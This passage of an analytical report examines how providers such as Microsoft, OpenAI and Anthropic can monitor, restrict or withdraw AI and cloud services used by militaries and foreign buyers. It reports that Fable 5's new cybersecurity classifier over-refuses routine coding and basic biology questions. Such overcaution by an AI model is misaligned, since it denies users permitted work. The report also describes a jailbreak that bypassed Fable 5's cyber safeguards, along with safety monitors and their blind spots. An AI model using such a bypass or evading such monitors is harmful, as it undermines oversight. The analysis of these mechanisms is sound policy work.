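The five measures are meant to help Microsoft learn more from the customer at the start and from its own employees later, and none involves reading customers' files. The review of clearances may be especially important, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a project is for but be forbidden to tell a manager in the United States. Microsoft has not said how it would resolve that conflict.

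Globes expected the ministry to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. The military's technology units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which had built data centres in Israel to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach.

### Whether a host should look

Smith defends the refusal to open files on grounds of both privacy and business, since customers need to trust Microsoft with their data. The argument is stronger than it may seem in this case, because Azure also stores data for banks, retailers and other governments. Any of them could lose its confidentiality if an allegation in the press were enough to make Microsoft search a customer's files. Checking Unit 8200's files would also have meant listening to intercepted calls, which would have exposed the people on them to more strangers.

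However, under this policy Microsoft bans mass surveillance but has no direct way to check for it. The unit reportedly began storing calls on Azure in 2022, and Microsoft acted in 2025, after employees and intelligence officers had passed information to journalists. Leaks are an unreliable way to detect misuse because they depend on people who may lose their jobs or break secrecy laws by speaking, and on a news organisation with the time to check what they say.

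Automated scanning would partly solve the problem. Software could search stored files without any employee seeing them, much as the new systems for customer-held AI records do, but only if the customer let it decrypt them. It might identify millions of Arabic telephone calls, but it could not determine whether a court had authorised the recordings or whether the people recorded were suspects.

That judgment is also disputed. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argues that the block could harm Israel's security, because stored calls let the military find conversations about planned attacks. Several of +972 Magazine's sources said the system had saved Israeli lives. Another officer said that when the military wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the stored calls. Even a host that inspected the data would have to decide which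 of these descriptions to accept, or apply its ban regardless of the benefits.

Berger thinks technology companies have to take on part of this role, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and agencies police themselves poorly. But he warns that if foreign companies readily cut off intelligence agencies, the agencies will stop relying on them, and the companies will lose whatever power they have to restrain them. He also asks where companies would draw the line, since an agency could also run a surveillance programme using Word and Excel. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025), questions whether monitoring customers should be a cloud provider's responsibility at all.

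Microsoft's policy seems right for most customers. A hospital should not have to accept searches of its records because an intelligence agency might misuse the same service. But Microsoft can require an intelligence agency to state in writing what it intends to store, without changing anything for the hospital. The agency might lie, but Microsoft could compare the statement with its own billing records and employees' reports, and would have a clearer breach to act on if the statement proved false.

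### What a transcription service would have revealed

If Microsoft had sold the ministry only a fixed service that turned Arabic speech into Hebrew text, the misuse would have looked like ordinary use of the service, as in the earlier example of unlawfully recorded calls.

Microsoft would still have learned more from the narrow service than from storage. A storage bill shows how many terabytes the customer stores, but those could contain anything. A transcription bill shows that the files contain speech, how many hours of it there are and usually the language. If the unit had sent a million calls an hour for transcription, at an assumed three minutes each, the service would have processed 1.2 million hours of speech a day. That is as much as 150 call centres would produce with 1,000 people each talking for eight hours. No ordinary business has that much Arabic conversation to translate, and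 Microsoft would also have known who the customer was.

The ministry did buy services of this kind. In Microsoft's internal data, Mednick and colleagues found heavy use of transcription and translation tools, but not the number of hours of calls the military processed. This use evidently did not lead Microsoft to stop the service before the press reports. A fixed service can give the provider better clues, but someone still has to decide that a large military customer's bill is worth questioning. If the ministry had run the same tools in the offline containers described earlier, Microsoft would not even have known how many hours were processed.

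The service also would not have revealed what happened to the text afterwards. One intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that software had caused targeting errors by mistranslating Arabic into Hebrew. Microsoft could have measured how often its translations were wrong, but only the military knew which ones had contributed to a strike.

On 7 December 2026, the Dutch group The Rights Forum and the campaign group Ekō filed a complaint asking the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care, prayer or family visits. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that, according to the groups, internal Microsoft logs link the app's monitoring, security and authentication functions to servers in the Netherlands, and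 that Amnesty International's Security Lab independently reviewed the whistleblower's records. If the authority finds a breach of EU privacy law, it can impose a fine of up to 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover for certain violations, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). Microsoft would have to decide whether to host the app, but it would not need to open any files to learn what the app is for, because its purpose is not hidden.

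## Models inside military networks: contract terms, cloud access and third-party systems

Microsoft could have opened the Israeli ministry's files but chose not to. A company whose model runs on a classified military network may not have that choice, because the military controls who enters the network and what information leaves it. In 2026, OpenAI said it would be able to check for itself that the US military kept to OpenAI's limits inside military networks, while Anthropic told a court that it could not see how the military used Claude there.

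Both companies were supplying the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the department hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes for up to $200 million each, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Scientific American reports that Anthropic had already made Claude available in late 2024 on a platform for classified information up to the "secret" level, which belonged to Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software.

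### The safeguards in OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February 2026, the day the Department of War broke with Anthropic over limits on Claude, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those made by a "social credit" system.

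OpenAI keeps the model on cloud servers, which military users send requests to, and supplies no copies for edge devices such as a drone's onboard computer. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. The likely reason is that such a weapon has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link and it can't reach a server.

OpenAI also runs protective software around the model, which it calls a safety stack and which includes classifiers. OpenAI can update these classifiers. The company says it keeps full control of the stack and will not supply a model without it.

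OpenAI engineers with security clearances also help the military use the system. Safety researchers with clearances are "in the loop", though OpenAI doesn't explain what they see or whether they can stop anything. A contract document dated 27 February confirms the engineers' role. They can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. An engineer there might notice a forbidden project, but the document describes the job as helping the military, not inspecting it. Secrecy rules may also prevent the engineer from telling managers who lack the right clearance, a problem Microsoft faces with employees who hold foreign clearances.

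The contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" but sets limits. OpenAI can end the agreement if the department breaks those limits.

| Safeguard | Mass domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | High-stakes automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only, no edge devices | Requests pass through servers where software can check them | The model cannot run on board a weapon | Requests pass through servers where software can check them |
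| Safety software run by OpenAI | Can look for requests to track Americans | Can look for requests to control a weapon | Can look for requests to score or judge people |
| Cleared staff | May learn where the data came from | May learn what the model is connected to | May learn whether a person reviews the answers |
| Contract | Bans deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Bans independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | Bans decisions that law or policy reserves for a human |

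OpenAI explains how the safeguards are meant to prevent surveillance and autonomous weapons. It gives no separate explanation for high-stakes decisions, so the last column applies its general description.

The contract's limits are narrower than the prohibitions they support. The weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In a July letter to the department, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. A department directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and she asked how the department decides what is appropriate.

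OpenAI says the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the department could not loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. The published text supports this most strongly for the weapons directive, which it cites with its 2023 date. The weapons clause refers to law, regulation and policy without a date.

Even if OpenAI's model runs only in the cloud, it could still make some weapons decisions. It could choose a target and send the coordinates to a missile that flies itself, which would not need its own copy of the model. Only the contract, the safety software and the staff could then prevent a strike that no person had considered.

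### Amendments and later agreements

On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added contract language that bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban includes surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sellers. Because the language uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it may not cover information about Americans that the military collects while pursuing someone else. Warren asked the department whether its contracts allow this.

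OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement before using its services. Its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert intelligence gathering, according to Fortune (2026). The clauses OpenAI published do not mention the excluded agencies. The Intercept reported that when a member of the public pressed Mulligan for the wording, she replied that she was not "obligated to share contract language".

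On 1 May the department announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes the aim of making the US military "an AI-first fighting force". Warren asked whether OpenAI's terms were still the same as in February. An archived copy of OpenAI's public account from July shows no update after 2 March, so outsiders cannot tell whether the May agreement changed the terms. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT became available for the military's unclassified work on 31 August.

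In September The Intercept published contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February contains a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network contracts, so this difference does not show that OpenAI won better terms.

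The papers also included a version of OpenAI's contract that asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it was an early draft and that it rejected the clause. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to a version with the same number, but this does not settle which text the two sides signed. Even if it was only a draft, the clause shows that the department wanted the model to refuse less often, though the model's ability to refuse is one of OpenAI's safeguards.

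### Whether OpenAI can verify how the military uses its model

OpenAI says its architecture will let it "independently verify" that the military does not cross its three lines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Amodei runs a competitor that had just lost its own deal, but Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, is also skeptical. She told The Intercept that the companies' close work with the military casts doubt on the limits they say they have set.

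The main difficulty is that a request may not reveal its purpose. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones meet every week. If the phones belong to a foreign militia, the analysis is ordinary intelligence work. If a data broker sold the table and the phones belong to Americans, the contract forbids it. The table may contain only numbers and coordinates, and the analyst may have removed the names for security reasons.

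Autonomous weapons present a similar problem, because the model can receive the same request whether or not a person will check its answer. An officer might ask it to rank 40 vehicles by how likely each is to be a missile launcher, then spend an hour checking the ranking. Software might send an identical request and pass the top result straight to a weapon.

Some breaches would be easier to find, for example if the coordinates were in Ohio, or if thousands of ranking requests arrived faster than anyone could read the answers. OpenAI's software could detect the second pattern if it keeps records and compares requests over time. OpenAI's account does not say whether it does, how staff would update classifiers inside a network they can enter only with the department's permission, or whether an alert could leave that network.

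The evidence for OpenAI's claim is therefore mostly OpenAI's own description, which includes no test results and no count of blocked requests. The blacked-out oversight section may give OpenAI access to records, or may give the government control over OpenAI's safeguards.

The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's experience. The military also ran Claude in a cloud, and Anthropic could not see the requests, so running a model in the cloud is not enough to give its maker visibility. But Anthropic did not operate the safety software there, whereas OpenAI says it operates the safety software in its own arrangement. Anthropic's experience therefore does not show that OpenAI's arrangement fails.

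### Claude inside Palantir's Maven system

Palantir built Maven Smart System, a specialised application for planning military operations. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a targeting demonstration in which a user selects a target that AI has detected and compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects through surveillance feeds. Computer vision and generative AI are separate parts of the system.

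Reports disagree about what Claude did in the war with Iran. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, write that Claude and other tools helped generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) says the tools generated and ranked targets and helped match weapons to them. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News for *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. It is unclear how the source could know this, since Anthropic says it has no access to usage records.

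The best account of Anthropic's access is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. The order covers Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers that reached the department through partners' platforms.

| | OpenAI, by its own account | Claude Gov, according to the court order |
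|---|---|---|
| Requests | Software run by OpenAI can check them | Anthropic cannot view them |
| Safety monitoring | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers | A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything |
| Changes after delivery | OpenAI can update its safeguards | Anthropic cannot alter the model or shut it down |
| Limits on use | Three prohibitions, with contract and technical safeguards | Contract bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

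AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a sworn statement that the company could provide updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. AIChief adds that the statement concerned a contractor-managed "air-gapped" system, meaning one with no connection to outside networks. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the government produced no evidence that Anthropic had such access, and the court treated its lack of access as undisputed.

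The monitor's risk scores are safety records that someone in the government or at a contractor could use to look for misuse. Anthropic cannot read them, even though its researchers know the most about how Claude fails.

### What the intermediary changes

An application like Maven would limit what a model maker could see, even if the maker could read every request. For example, an officer might press a button to summarise reports about a building. The application would gather the reports, add its own instructions and send them to the model, then display the answer beside maps and results from other software. The model maker would see a request for a summary, but not the button or the maps, and would not learn whether the officer then ordered a strike.

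The intermediary also stands between Anthropic and the department in the contract. The department's platform partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so Anthropic has to rely partly on them to pass on its limits and report any breach.

This happened after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites press reports that the operation used Claude and that Anthropic then contacted Palantir with concerns about how it was used. The government later complained in court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the technology's use in a conversation with a software vendor, which may refer to the same exchange. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A company without records has to ask what happened, and in this dispute the government treated such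 a question as a reason for distrust.

Palantir is better placed than OpenAI to understand the requests because it designed the application and knows what each function is for. OpenAI would have to guess this from the text. Whoever operates the application and keeps its records can therefore recognise misuse more easily than the model maker can. Public sources do not show what Palantir can see once Maven is running on a military network.

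The military may not have useful records either. Its spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The military may log requests to the software without linking them to particular strikes. If so, Anthropic could not determine what Claude had contributed to a strike, even with full access to the logs.

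### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Amnesty International reported that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. US Central Command was using Maven, which included Claude, and hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike. "I don't know what role Claude or any other AI had," he said, and explained that Anthropic did not have access to that information. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision and he thought that principle "was obeyed here".

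The Next Web found these statements difficult to reconcile. Amodei may have been relying on the general rule that a person approves each strike, which is weaker evidence than a record of what happened that day. His answer also shows a limit of Anthropic's policy, which prohibits lethal autonomous warfare. A strike on a mistaken target would not violate that prohibition if a person had approved it. OpenAI's three prohibitions have the same gap. A monitor could detect every forbidden use and still miss such an error.

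The Pentagon began investigating the strike in March and interviewed service members involved in it. The Pentagon also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A Senate committee voted to restrict the travel budget of Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, until he released the investigation's findings, according to Amnesty International USA. Then, in July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

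Leaked accounts differ on what caused the school strike. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. According to Erfan's (2026) newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Even if true, this would not show that Claude had recommended it, because Maven contains several AI tools.

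### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The dispute over Claude began when the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He set a deadline of 27 February, then publicly accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and declared the company a supply chain risk.

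The government argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to use force within the law. It says that a private company answers to its owners, and that commanders can't plan an operation around a tool its maker might withdraw. Its most specific evidence came from Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, who said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits. If so, Anthropic would have had a say during an operation, when a delay could get people killed.

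Anthropic answered that it had never tried to restrict a particular operation and offered to help the department move to another supplier. In March it proposed a clause stating that the licence gave Anthropic no right to "control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". It also argued that its limits reflected what it knew about Claude's reliability, and that a manufacturer knows more about this than a customer does.

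The government has a strong case against an approval call or a hidden off switch, but a weaker one against a limit that both sides accept before the department buys the model, because the department can refuse the terms and buy from another supplier. The District Court agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier, but ruled on 27 August that the supply chain designation and the wider ban on Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) described an appeal as likely. A related case was still open before a Washington appeals court, whose judges had seemed doubtful of Anthropic's position in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

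OpenAI's arrangement seems to give it more practical power than Anthropic had. If OpenAI's classifiers work as described, they could block a lawful request during an operation, and OpenAI could update them. Anthropic could not change Claude after delivery. The department may have accepted OpenAI's safeguards because the limits in its contract largely follow existing law and policy, or because the blacked-out section gives the government a say in how the classifiers work.

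### Edge deployment

Anthropic already had no records from Claude's air-gapped installation and no way to make changes to it. A cloud system still keeps the model in one place, where the government and its contractors can log requests and replace the model for everyone. Edge deployment can remove these abilities for the military as well as the model maker.

Suppose an army loads a model onto 500 drones. Each drone stores its own log, which is destroyed when the drone hits its target. If engineers later discover that the model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, they have to replace the model on every remaining drone. Drones in the air or out of radio contact will keep the old version. The maker could set the model to expire, as Microsoft does with its offline containers, but an army would be reluctant to buy a weapon that stops working on a fixed date.

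Autonomous drones are already in use. The Intercept cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones whose software runs on Nvidia chips. A chip maker is even further removed from how its product is used than Anthropic was, since it may not know which model its chips are running.

OpenAI's ban on edge devices applies only to the models it supplies under the agreement. The department's other suppliers include Reflection, a start-up that DW describes as making open-source AI. A customer could install such AI on its own equipment. OpenAI also publishes some models that anyone can download. The military could run one of these on a drone, if it fits, without sending any requests to OpenAI's servers.

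## Switching a model off worldwide: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the sale of AI abroad

Anthropic could shut down the models it sold commercially, though not Claude on the military's network. On 12 June 2026 it shut down the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and by about 10 pm Eastern time Anthropic had taken both offline for everyone.

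At the time, the same government was promoting American AI abroad through a new export programme. The shutdown gave foreign buyers a practical reason to ask who could switch off the AI they were buying.

### From the first call to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, were testing Fable 5 when they found a jailbreak that bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

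A source at Anthropic told Axios that the 90-minute deadline mentioned in news reports came from a phone call at 1 pm on 12 June, not from the written order. In the call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the written order arrived, and Anthropic left the models running.

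Fortune (2026) also attributes the deadline to a source familiar with Anthropic, so both reports may rely on the same person. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Four members of Congress later wrote to the Commerce Department to ask how much warning it had given (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

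The order took effect immediately. The times of the status notices below come from IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026).

| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm, 12 June | Anthropic receives the order | – |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | 3 hours 29 minutes |
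| 9:26 pm | AWS posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 4:25 am, 13 June | Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes customers' requests to AI models, reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 hours 4 minutes |

Anthropic could cut off access through its own website and API, but on Amazon Bedrock it had to ask AWS to do so. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant on the same day and kept the other Claude models running. Netlify's customers had probably been getting errors for hours before Netlify posted its notice.

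Anthropic acted far faster than xAI did over Grok's image editing. But the order threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the timing shows how quickly a host can withdraw a model when compelled. A host may act much more slowly on its own judgment.

### Why Anthropic switched off everyone

The order covered users abroad and foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Blocking traffic from other countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered, for example, a French engineer working in Boston.

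Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a request comes from and a credit card shows who pays, but neither shows citizenship.

Customers' products made this even harder. Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses software from a Texas company, which sends doctors' notes to Fable 5 for summarising. Anthropic's customer is the Texas company, and nothing in the requests shows that one of the doctors is Canadian. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for such indirect access through internal tools and automated agents, as well as for direct logins.

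Anthropic could have asked every user for a passport, but this would have taken longer than one evening. Selective access became possible two weeks later, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a short list of known organisations. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

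Even a quick nationality check might not have kept the models running for Americans. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei realised the order meant taking the models offline and phoned the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, the government wanted a complete withdrawal and used an export rule to get it.

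Lawyers questioned whether the rule applied. Export-control experts quoted by Dawn said companies generally provide AI models through remote access, which the regulations do not control. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later confirmed to Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

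### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The jailbreak mattered because Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert, and only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using the same ability.

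The government also had an older complaint about who could use an earlier Mythos model. It had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

Anthropic objected that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly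 all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

Anthropic's later tests supported its account of the technique. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, anyone who could use one of the other models still had the demonstrated ability after the shutdown.

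Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending software ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

However, this evidence does not fully answer the government's concern, because a better jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the user the abilities of Mythos, while a jailbreak of a weaker model gives only that model's abilities. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level the administration considered a national security threat. Anthropic says Amazon's technique exposed nothing specific to Mythos. The government ran its own tests, but most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and people who agree with it.

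On that evidence, the finding justified an urgent investigation more clearly than a worldwide shutdown. The administration's best argument for going further concerned Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access.

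### The return and the new filter

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. A US official quoted by Axios said that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, judged the first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirms that it was working on Amazon's cloud the same day.

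Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That percentage covers one known technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so a user whose request Anthropic redirects to it may still get much the same answer. The filter is useful mainly because it keeps suspicious kinds of requests away from a model that might be able to do much more with them.

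Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days about restricted coding tasks and about refusals of basic questions in biology, which the new cybersecurity filter was not meant to cover.

### Three responses and their precision

Within a few months, Anthropic had withdrawn a model, suspended a customer and filtered one kind of request. The suspended customer was a global telecommunications company. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly ended the customer's access to Mythos after a government request. Other news reports suggested the customer was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

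| Response | Who lost what | What Anthropic had to know | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Every customer lost both models for every task | Which models to remove | Under five hours |
| Suspend an account | One company lost Mythos for every task | Which customer to cut off | "Quickly", according to a source close to Anthropic |
| Filter one kind of request | Fable users lost its answers to requests the classifier flags | What the suspect requests look like | 18 days until the controls ended, including government tests |

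Suspending a customer is a precise measure if the provider can easily identify the right one. Suspending customers would not have helped with the jailbreak, because anyone with access to Fable 5 could have tried it. Filtering let a novelist or an accountant keep using the model, but Anthropic first had to learn what to filter and persuade the government that the filter worked.

Fable 5 already had classifiers for cybersecurity, so Anthropic might have been able to act faster by sending everything that looked like security work to Opus 4.8 while it trained a better one. Programmers would have lost a lot, but most other people would have noticed nothing. This would not have satisfied the order, which barred foreign nationals from using the models for any purpose.

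### If Anthropic had delivered copies

All three responses depended on Anthropic or its partners running the model. If Anthropic had instead sent copies of Mythos to the roughly 160 organisations on its expanded list, it would have had to ask each of them to delete the model in order to withdraw it. If 95% complied, about eight would still have a working copy, and someone could obtain the model by stealing any one of those copies.

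Anthropic could have built an expiry date into each copy, as Microsoft does with its offline containers. If each copy needed a new licence every month, and the renewal dates were spread evenly, the copies would keep running for about 15 days on average after an order to stop. A skilled customer might also remove the licence check.

Suspending one customer would have been no easier. Anthropic could have withheld updates and sued the customer for breaking the licence, but the customer's copy would have kept working in the meantime.

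A new filter would have applied only to customers who installed it, and anyone able to alter the software could have run the model without it. Each customer would also have needed Opus 4.8, either as a second copy or over the internet, to answer the redirected requests. The same problems arise with drones and other edge deployments, where reaching each device is also difficult.

Export controls can do more before delivery than after it, because the government can refuse a licence to ship a copy but has no practical way to recall one. The June order was unusual because hosting made it so effective, even though lawyers doubted that export law covered a hosted model.

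### What the American AI Exports Program offers

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that foreign governments often struggle to choose among many separate American products, while Chinese companies sell simple, ready-to-use packages.

The programme asks companies to form groups, called consortia, that can each deliver a "full-stack" package. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from a German policy institute, lists the five layers:

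- hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, networks and cloud services
- data pipelines, the systems that collect and prepare data
- AI models
- cybersecurity measures
- applications for particular sectors

A country buying a package for its hospitals might get a data centre, software to organise patient records, a language model, protection against intruders and an application that drafts discharge letters.

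At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. The rules exclude Chinese companies and Chinese open-weight models. A foreign "national champion" can sometimes lead on hardware, infrastructure or models, but only in its own country. The French company Mistral, for example, could supply the model for a package sold in France but not for one sold in Brazil. GPPi points out that the Commerce Department chooses consortia largely at its own discretion, without published scoring.

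Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026, so the last weeks overlapped with the Fable shutdown. The department received 78 applications. Officials said this was more than expected, while former officials told Politico they had expected far more.

In November it selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, and it now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). A second route was due to open on 30 November for groups formed around a specific foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

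Selected consortia get government help with marketing, priority in export reviews and access to federal lending programmes, but no contract. In *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, Stan (2026) mentions the priority reviews among the advantages for Salesforce. None of these benefits guarantees that the US government will not later order a supplier to switch off its model.

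### Hardware, cloud services or applications

The executive order left open whether companies should sell equipment to foreign customers or run services for them. That choice largely determines what the supplier can later see and stop.

| What the buyer gets | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop | What the buyer keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that it owns | Little about its use | Future deliveries, updates and support | The machines and any model installed on them |
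| A cloud service run by an American company | The customer's identity and how much computing it uses; sometimes content | Any account, or the whole service | Its own backups |
| A hosted application | The customer, the task and how often people use it | The application or the model behind it | Any records it has exported |

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, advised the government to favour cloud services run by American companies, whether from inside or outside the buyer's country. It cited speed, scale, "stickiness" and security. A company can start serving a new country from an existing data centre and add capacity as demand grows, while a new data centre can take years to build.

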